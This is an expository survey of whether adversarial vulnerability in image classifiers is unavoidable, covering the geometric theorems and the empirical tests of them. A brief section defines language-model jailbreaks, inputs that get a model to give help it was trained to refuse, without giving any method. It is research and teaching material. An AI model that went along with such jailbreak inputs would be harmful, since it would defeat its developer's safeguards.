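# Arguments that adversarial vulnerability is unavoidable, and how they fared

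## What adversarial examples are and what "unavoidable" could mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "panda". These classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until it produces the right labels for a large set of example pictures. Such a network can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on almost any of them after an attacker makes a change too small for any viewer to notice. From 2018 on, several groups of researchers argued that this weakness follows from mathematics or from the limits of learning, and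 that engineering alone will not remove it. Their claims varied a good deal, and so did their definitions of an adversarial example.

In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person. The network's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the image. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's own scale, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A standard 8-bit PNG file could not store the change, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

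### The discovery

Two papers from 2013 first demonstrated the effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the image closest to the original that a network would give a chosen wrong label. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an image that people could hardly tell from the original. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

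Ordinary sensitivity to noise does not explain this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Images made to fool one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested the second network on images made to fool the first. When they scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same strength.

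The other paper came out of computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) were concerned with spam filters and malware detectors, which attackers are always trying to get past. They tested their attack on handwritten digits and on detectors of malicious PDF files, and found the detectors easy to evade. They also capped the distance between the original and the altered item, but their cap represented the attacker's effort, or how much an item can change and still do its job. A spammer, for example, can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

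### Budgets, attacks and defences

An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a picture of something else. Every claim about robustness therefore assumes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm measures the size of a change. For a change δ with entries δ₁, …, δₙ, one per pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary distance √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single |δᵢ|. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries.

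In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ budget for these pictures is 0.031, or 8 steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels. An attacker who changes every number by the full 0.031 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, while opposite corners of the space are about 55 apart.

The norm of a perturbation only roughly matches how visible it is to people. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a classifier labels "traffic light" after an ℓ∞ attack, which leaves visible damage in the smooth sky. An ℓ0 attack on the same photograph changes pixels in the grass, where the changes are hard to see.

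Most attacks use gradients. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a picture, then adjusts the weights to lower that error. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed, does the same calculation for each pixel, and changes the pixels to raise the error. The simplest version changes every pixel by ε in a single step. Stronger versions take many small steps and, after each one, bring the total change back within the allowed limit.

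Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny steps are enough. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results, then shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the total by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. With 10,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and a shift of 0.01, the total changes by 1.

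Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack could lower this figure, so it is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and establishing a minimum requires a proof. Szegedy and colleagues suggested basing such a proof on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small enough constant rules out adversarial examples. However, the bounds they computed for the eight main layers of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image network, multiply to nearly 800,000, which is far too large to guarantee anything.

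The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, S for the set of permitted changes, L for the error measure, and E for the average over pictures x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. Their networks kept more than 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they ran.

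### Three formal definitions

In that formula, y is the label of the original picture, and the model must return it whatever the attacker does within S. Other papers use different definitions. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature into three types. Write h(x) for the model's answer on an input x, c(x) for the correct answer, and x′ for the changed input, which must lie within the budget.

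| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | If the classifier is perfect (h = c) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the model's answer has changed | such inputs can exist |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer is wrong for the original input | such inputs can exist |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the changed input | no such input exists |

The last column follows from a kind of problem that Diochnos and colleagues worked through. Suppose a form has a thousand tick-boxes and should be approved exactly when ten particular boxes are all ticked. A classifier that has learned this rule never makes a mistake. Forms are filled in at random, and an attacker can change up to five boxes on each. Reversing the decision takes i changes if i of the ten ticks are missing, and one change if none are. The attacker can therefore reverse the decision on every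 form with at most five missing, which is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252)/1,024, or 62%, of forms. By the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the classifier is vulnerable on 62% of its inputs. By the error-region definition it is vulnerable on none, because the attacker's changes also change the correct decision, and the classifier still gets it right.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose the model requires a hundred ticks, those ten and ninety irrelevant ones. Changing its answer on a random form now takes about 50 changes to the form on average, so the model looks very stable. But about five changes are enough to produce a form that deserves approval and that the model rejects.

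For small changes to photographs, the definitions nearly agree. An accurate model usually has h(x) = c(x), and a change too small to see leaves the correct label unchanged, so c(x′) = c(x). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. In theorems the definitions can differ, because the algebra doesn't restrict ε to changes that preserve the correct label. A theorem about error regions applies only to models that already make some mistakes. A theorem about corrupted instances also applies to perfect classifiers, but at the risk of counting real changes of class as attacks.

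### Four claims under one word

Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach". Pessimism grew the following year, after attackers had broken most of the published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that six failed completely and one failed in part. Shafahi and colleagues cited these failures as their reason for asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable.

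"Inevitable" and "unavoidable" have since referred to at least four different claims. Each claim is relative to a limit on how much the input can be changed, because every classifier fails without one.

The *existence claim* is that no classifier can be robust on the data in question, however it is designed or obtained. The theorems from high-dimensional geometry are meant to prove this claim. A single classifier that stayed accurate under every permitted change would refute it, and human observers would count if they stayed accurate under the same perturbation budget. Showing that real images violate a theorem's assumptions would remove that argument for the claim but leave the claim itself open. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are in roughly that position. They hold that a robust classifier could reasonably exist if each class occupied a small region well apart from the others, and they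 leave undecided whether present vulnerability comes from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

The *data claim* is that a robust classifier may exist, but identifying it takes more examples than anyone could collect. A method that learned from a dataset of practical size and stayed robust on new test pictures would refute this claim. Human vision would not refute it as readily, because someone would first have to work out how much evolution and years of seeing contribute. Shafahi and colleagues note that the provable defences of the time guaranteed robustness on the training pictures, but that this robustness often failed to carry over to new ones. A shortage of data would produce that pattern, but so could other causes.

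The *computation claim* is that, even with enough data, finding the robust classifier would take infeasible computation, or the classifier would have to be infeasibly large. Training a robust model of feasible size with a feasible amount of computation would refute it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, but this doesn't establish whether the required capacity is infeasible.

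The *training claim* is that standard training will not find a robust classifier, even where one is attainable. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar claim in 2014. They noted that a network with enough units can represent any function to any accuracy, including robust ones, but that ordinary training never specifies that the function should resist attack. To refute the training claim, someone would have to train a network without attacked inputs or any other robustness term in the training objective, and find that it withstood strong attacks.

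If the existence claim, the data claim or the computation claim is true, standard training will fail, but it can also fail when all three are false. Evidence that many networks have been broken therefore supports the training claim but is only weak evidence for the existence claim. Vulnerability is inherent if every model of a task must have it, given the task's data and the permitted attack, and contingent if it comes from how people currently build and train models and another model of the same task could lack it. Only the existence claim asserts that vulnerability is inherent. If that claim is false but the data claim or the computation claim is true, the vulnerability is contingent but may still be permanent in practice.

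### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or set it to refuse. Jailbreaks usually target language models, which answer requests written in ordinary text. They count as adversarial examples under the broad definition that *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* takes from Goodfellow, which covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They differ from the altered panda in two ways.

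First, the change need not be small. A jailbreak does not have to pass for a harmless original, and often there is no original, because the attacker can write the whole text from scratch at any length. Effort limits such an attacker, so the problem is closer to the one Biggio's spammers faced than to altering an image without anyone noticing.

Second, there is no agreed correct label. Viewers agree that the photograph shows a panda, but reasonable graders differ on whether a model should have refused to give a particular answer about chemistry or network security. That judgment depends on the developer's policy and on how a grader reads the answer. Without an original input to compare against, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can't be applied. The error-region definition still applies, but it needs a correct answer c(x′) for every input, and people disagree about what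 the correct answer to a jailbreak is.

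## The argument from high-dimensional geometry

The main argument for the existence claim, that no classifier can be robust on the data in question, relies on a geometric property called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a fixed share of the space. If that set is a classifier's error set, meaning all the inputs it gets wrong, then almost every input is close to an error.

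### Half a sphere and a thin strip

An equator divides the unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre, into two halves. In three dimensions, adding a strip 0.1 wide to one half raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 500 dimensions, the same strip raises it to at least 94.8%. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, at most one seven-millionth of the surface lies outside the half-sphere and its strip.

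The squares of the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere must add up to 1. With n coordinates, the average square is 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator, and in both of these examples almost all of it lies within 0.1.

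The ε-expansion of a set consists of every point within distance ε of it. For a half-sphere in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface, the ε-expansion covers at least this share of the sphere:

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

By the isoperimetric inequality, no set that covers half the sphere has a smaller ε-expansion than a half-sphere. The inequality is related to the fact that a ball has the least surface area of all shapes with a given volume. Splitting a set into pieces or stretching it thin gives it more border, so it expands faster. A classifier's regions are unlikely to be half-spheres, but the formula still gives the minimum expansion for any region that covers at least half the sphere, so a theorem built on it can apply to every classifier.

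### An experiment with two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this geometry on an artificial task. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point comes from. A classifier can do this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is below, say, 1.15.

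They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient attack from random points on the inner sphere, moving the point back onto that sphere after each step so that the correct answer never changed. Any mistake the attack found was therefore an adversarial example by all three formal definitions. The average distance to the nearest mistake was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no mistakes, though this doesn't prove there were none.

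Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Write μ(E) for the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, and d(E) for the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Errors are farthest from everything else, on average, when they form a single round cap around a pole. Any one coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with share μ(E) has to begin at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of the bell curve lies below. A typical point is near height zero, which makes the largest possible average distance

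d(E) ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n

In 500 dimensions, √n is about 22.4. An error rate of 1% therefore limits the average distance to 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million limits it to 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Doubling the limit in this way requires cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000. An average distance of 0.30 would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion. The measured distance of 0.18 is consistent with these limits, because a network that made one error in ten million could reach at most 0.23.

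They also trained 60 networks of three designs on datasets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for that error rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million weights did no better by this measure than a much simpler one. On this task, then, adversarial examples followed from the ordinary error rate rather than from a separate flaw in the networks, and the only way to increase the distance much was to make fewer errors.

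The formula gives no limit for a model without errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Its decision boundary was always an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, with 500 coefficients, and it made no errors if every coefficient lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in that range, and the model had no adversarial examples on either sphere. After training on a fixed set of one million points, 325 were outside the range, yet the model still made no errors on 20 million random test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point in directions where they don't.

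Another run started the same model from a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training. The model's average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again, because the training objective rewarded average confidence and did not directly track errors. The vulnerability in this experiment was avoidable, since the task has a robust solution and a suitable model found it with enough data. The experiment supports the data claim and the training claim better than the existence claim.

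### Classes spread over a sphere or a cube

A theorem that establishes the existence claim must also cover classifiers that make no errors. Shafahi and colleagues proved such a theorem by applying the isoperimetric inequality to the regions a classifier assigns to each class. They used the corrupted-instance definition, under which the classifier's answer is correct if it matches the original point's class.

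In the sphere version of their proof, c is any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, a condition that at most one class can fail. The region outside class c then covers at least half of the sphere, so the share of the sphere farther than ε from that region is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). A member of class c is safe only if it lies in this remaining part, where the classifier labels it correctly and no point with another label is within ε.

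The remaining step is to limit how much of class c can fit into the leftover part. Let V_c be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. The leftover part can then contain at most V_c times its own share of the surface. So the classifier either gets a random member of class c wrong already, or an adversarial example exists within ε of it, with a probability of at least

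1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about −15.4 and the leftover share is about 1.3 in ten million. If two classes each fill half of the sphere evenly, V_c is 2 and fewer than three members in ten million are safe from a step of 0.1. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

The theorem guarantees nothing once V_c passes about 7.4 million, because the formula then gives a negative probability. A class could reach that density by occupying less than one part in 7.4 million of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions this is not very restrictive, since a cap that begins only 0.093 above the equator is already that small. If one class fills this cap and another fills the opposite one, a classifier that divides the sphere at the equator labels every point in both classes correctly under any change smaller than 0.093. Whether the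 theorem guarantees anything depends heavily on how spread out the classes are.

In the example with two half-spheres, the corrupted-instance definition counts real changes of class as attacks. The classifier that splits the sphere at the equator makes no errors, but nearly every point counts as vulnerable because it lies less than 0.1 from the equator. The same problem arises for photographs only if a change of size ε can alter what the picture shows, which can't be determined from geometry.

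Pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, where a half-sphere has no direct counterpart. Shafahi and colleagues got around this with a change of variables. They started from vectors whose entries each follow a bell curve, for which mathematicians know the exact isoperimetric inequality. Applying the function Φ to each entry turns the bell curve into an even spread between 0 and 1. Since Φ never rises more steeply than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, this step shrinks every distance by at least that factor, and sets in the cube expand at least √(2π) times as fast as their bell-curve counterparts. For ℓ2 changes of size ε, the probability of an error or an adversarial example is at least

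1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U_c is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a typo that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, so a step of ε = 1 gives a guarantee of 99.3% for an evenly spread class in a cube of any dimension. But the step becomes smaller relative to the cube as the dimension n grows, because the cube's longest diagonal is √n. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

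The guarantee is also fragile. If just eight of the 3,072 values stayed below one half in every picture of a class, U_c would be at least 256, and the guarantee for ε = 1 would be vacuous.

The choice of norm matters just as much. An attacker who can change individual values by any amount needs to change only 128 of the 3,072 to get 99% of an evenly spread class misclassified. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which most experiments use, the main formula gives no useful bound at the usual budget of 0.031. A better proof could not improve the bound much in general, because Shafahi and colleagues found sets whose ℓ∞ expansions nearly match it. A sharper version helps when there are many classes. If a class evenly fills a thousandth of the cube and the classifier assigns it a region of that size, at least 23% of its members are misclassified or vulnerable at 0.031.

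### Images from a smooth generator

Almost all the pictures in an evenly filled cube look like static. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that every image comes from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. Each number follows a bell curve. This assumption suits photographs better, and neural-network generators were already producing natural-looking pictures at the time.

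The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. Any classifier of pictures then also divides up the space of latent vectors, and the isoperimetric inequality for bell curves puts most latent vectors close to a boundary between classes. Because the generator is smooth, a short step across that boundary produces only a small change in the picture. If no class makes up more than half of the data, the share of pictures for which a change of size η or less alters the classifier's answer is at least

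1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this comes to 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues scaled the pictures so that their average size equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is then about 20% of the size of a picture when d is 100, and about 2% when d is 10,000. The relative size of the change therefore depends on d, the dimension of the latent vector, and not directly on the number of pixels.

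The altered picture in this argument is itself an output of the generator, so the attacker never has to leave the set of natural-looking images. Allowing other changes can only make the attack easier, but Fawzi and colleagues showed that it need not make it much easier. Any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. To fool the modified classifier, an arbitrary change must be at least half as large as the smallest change that fools the original classifier within the generator's outputs.

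They also showed that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, and no class is too large, a single small change alters both classifiers' answers on nearly as many pictures as before, with the share falling by at most 2δ. This makes shared adversarial examples unsurprising for accurate models. In transfer experiments, a change found by attacking one model usually works on the other, but the result doesn't imply this.

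The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so a classifier counts as vulnerable even when it is right to change its answer, as when a smooth generator gradually turns a picture of one class into a picture of another. Fawzi and colleagues inferred that if images came from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent vector, small changes would fool human viewers too. If human vision withstands such changes, natural images must have some other structure.

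Their bounds were also far larger than the changes that fooled actual networks. They trained generators with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and estimated how smooth the generators were. The theorem then implied that, for a quarter of the pictures, any classifier's answer could be altered by a change of at most 36% of the average picture's size on SVHN and 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a change of about 0.02% was enough to alter an ordinary network's answer on a quarter of the pictures. An adversarially trained network required about 0.2%, which was still 50 times smaller than the bound. A cautious estimate of smoothness may account for part of the gap, but the theorem can't explain why these networks failed at changes so much smaller than the bound.

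### Any concentrated space

All of these proofs rely on the underlying space being concentrated. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) isolated this property in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They described a space by its concentration function α(b), the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set covering at least half of it. The space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Their theorem requires only an upper bound on α, not a sphere, cube or exact isoperimetric inequality.

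Suppose a classifier's error set has a share larger than α(b). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. If instead at least half lay farther away than b, then by the definition of α, all but at most a share α(b) of the space would lie within b of that distant half. The error set is too big to fit into what remains, so some error would lie within b of a point in the distant half, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again to the inputs within b of an error shows that if α(b₂) is at most γ, at least a share 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b + b₂ of an error.

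Many familiar spaces satisfy α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂, once distances are scaled so that the size of the space stays fixed. Mathematicians call them normal Lévy families. For a classifier with error rate μ, the budget is then at most about

(√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n)

which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The sphere and the cube are examples, and so are all inputs made up of independent parts, whatever the distribution of each part. For these, an earlier inequality gives concrete numbers. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with 3,072 independent parts, changing 169 of the parts, or 5.5%, is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. With a million parts, about 0.3% is enough.

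Although general, this result applies only to classifiers that already make some errors, because Mahloujifar and colleagues used the error-region definition. It therefore ties robustness to accuracy, as the concentric spheres result did, and leaves open whether a robust classifier exists.

Even if adversarial examples exist, they might take too much computation to find. Shafahi and colleagues listed this as a possible way around their own theorems. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later ruled it out for inputs with independent parts, as long as the classifier's initial error rate is not negligible. The paper gives attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

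### The limits the authors set

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that if real data behaved like their spheres, better robustness would require fewer errors on new inputs, and a model with no errors would have no adversarial examples. They did not conclude that robustness is impossible, but their formula implies that it could require a very low error rate. For the nearest error to be an average distance of 0.1 away on the sphere, a model needs an error rate of about 1.3% in 500 dimensions and about one in 70 million in 3,072.

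Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether images form a concentrated space to future work. For the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, the corresponding question is how dense the classes are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since found evidence that real image classes occupy regions so small that the guarantee for the cube is vacuous.

Shafahi and colleagues discussed two possible ways around their result, very dense classes and classifiers that may answer "don't know". A classifier of the second kind could label only a small part of the cube and avoid wrong answers elsewhere, but an attacker could still push pictures into the unlabelled part and make the classifier useless. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but the limit depends on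 the data, the attacker's budget and the norm. They thought the limit for real images was impossible to calculate, because the exact distribution of those images can't be known, but suspected that for complex images it might be much worse than intuition suggests.

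## Whether real images meet the geometric assumptions

Every image dataset is a sample from the unknown distribution of real images, so researchers can use it to test whether images are concentrated and to estimate how dense their classes are.

### Where the errors could lie among handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in the same paper as their concentric spheres, to see whether a version of their sphere formula could hold for MNIST, whose digits each consist of 784 numbers. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but MNIST digits vary mostly along about 100 directions, so errors in some places would be much farther from the other digits than errors elsewhere. They made a straight cut across the direction of greatest variation, leaving 1% of the training digits beyond it, and treated that whole region as an imaginary error set. The set also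 contained 1% of the test digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a test digit to the set was 6.59.

On MNIST, an ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the nearest error to an image was 1.3 away on average. That is at most a fifth of the greatest distance its error rate allowed, whereas networks trained on the spheres had come close to that limit. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its average distance was about 5.0. That figure is probably somewhat high, since an attack can miss the nearest error, but the comparison suggests that a network can gain robustness on MNIST without becoming more accurate.

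A cut across a direction in which the digits vary little had the opposite effect. The set beyond it contained only 0.01% of the digits but was just 0.084 away on average, so for these digits the position of the errors matters far more than their number.

### Enlarging a picture without adding detail

High-resolution classifiers are often easier to fool than low-resolution ones. The theorem for the cube seems to explain this, provided that the density of the classes stays fixed as the number of dimensions grows, but Shafahi and colleagues showed that this condition can fail badly. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the limit on robustness for the enlarged digits, measured in ℓ2 distance, is exactly b times the limit for the originals. The ℓ2 size of the image also grows b times, so the limit stays the same relative to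 the size of the image.

A robust classifier for small digits can be used on enlarged ones by first averaging each b × b block back into a single pixel. Averaging divides the ℓ2 size of a perturbation by at least b, so the combined classifier withstands changes b times as large. Conversely, a classifier for enlarged digits can be used on small ones by enlarging them first. The density of each class rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

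Networks with ordinary training instead became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training process, since the theorem rules out a fundamental cause. After adversarial training, the perturbation that a network could withstand roughly doubled from 28 × 28 images to 56 × 56, and doubled again at 112 × 112. The theorem predicts the same growth for the limit on robustness.

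"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" also compares MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to the photographs' lower class density, because photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure the density, and the difference could also arise because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn.

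### Estimating concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) generalized the MNIST test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For a given error rate and perturbation budget, they searched for the error set that the fewest images could reach. They could not check every possible set, so for ℓ∞ changes they considered only sets made up of everything outside a limited number of high-dimensional boxes, which they placed around dense clusters of training images. To measure the expansion of such a set, they shrank each box by ε on every side and counted the test images outside the shrunken boxes. They proved that the best result converges to the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together, but their search method may not find the best boxes.

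Using 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that contained 5.9% of the test images and expanded to 18.1% at the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). A classifier that made mistakes only in that set would have a robust accuracy of about 82%. The network of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of ordinary images wrong and about 53% wrong under attack. For a fairer comparison, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a larger set, which contained 14.2% of the images and expanded to 29.2%. That leaves a gap of about 24 percentage points that concentration can't account for. The gap on MNIST was small. At a budget of 0.3, a set with 1.35% of the digits expanded to 8.3%, while attacks fooled the trained network on 10.7%. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

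Any slowly expanding set gives a lower bound on the robustness limit, so a better search can raise the estimate. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single half space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, much as Gilmer and colleagues had done. An exact formula gives the distance from any image to the boundary, and the estimates stabilize with about a tenth of the data. The estimated limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from about 82% to above 93%. Prescott and colleagues argued that concentration should not be considered even the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the datasets they tested.

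Neither group built a classifier with these error sets, and such a classifier would be strange. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrated why with two bell-shaped clusters of points, one for each class. The error set that expands most slowly lies at the far end of one cluster, where every point and all its neighbours belong to the same class. To match the estimated limit, a classifier would therefore have to make its errors where the task is easiest.

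They therefore considered only error sets that contain ambiguous images. Their measure of ambiguity uses labels that many people gave to the same CIFAR-10 pictures:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 40% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.8, and if everyone chooses "cat" it is 0. The images that the best models misclassified had much higher average uncertainty than random sets of images. When Zhang and Evans required the error set to be about as ambiguous as those images, the estimated limit on robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. They suggested that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. They based this threshold on existing models, so the reduced limit applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are at least that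 ambiguous. A future classifier could make different mistakes. It could also make none, and all of these estimates assume some minimum error rate.

### Localized classes

A perfect classifier escapes the limits based on error sets, but not the theorems for classes spread over a sphere or a cube. Those theorems give no guarantee when the classes are dense enough. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that robustness in fact requires dense classes. They called such classes "concentrated", but *localized*, the term that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, avoids confusion with concentration of measure. A class is localized at rate a if some region contains nearly all of it and has a volume of at most

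C · exp(−an)

where n is the number of dimensions and C is a constant. Their theorem applies to data inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier is correct on at least a share 1 − δ of the data under every ℓ2 change up to ε, then at least one class must be localized at rate ε, with at most a share δ of it outside the region.

A member of a class is safe only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Removing an outer layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. For ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, this is less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰. If most of the class is safe, most of it must lie within that remaining volume.

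Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a region containing all but a share δ of its data, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then a classifier exists that is wrong on at most a share δ + γ of the data under any change up to ε.

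They gave an example on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with distances from P distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions, the density of the first class rises without limit near P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes and is robust, because a change of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second class is close enough to cross.

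This result doesn't provide a general way to find the classifier, so it doesn't refute the claims about data, computation and training. It does make the existence claim for images depend on localization and separation, two properties that researchers can try to measure.

### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images with different labels are in four datasets. One was Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For every image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances were several times the largest perturbation usually allowed in adversarial attacks.

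| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. In SVHN, these came to three of 73,257 training images.

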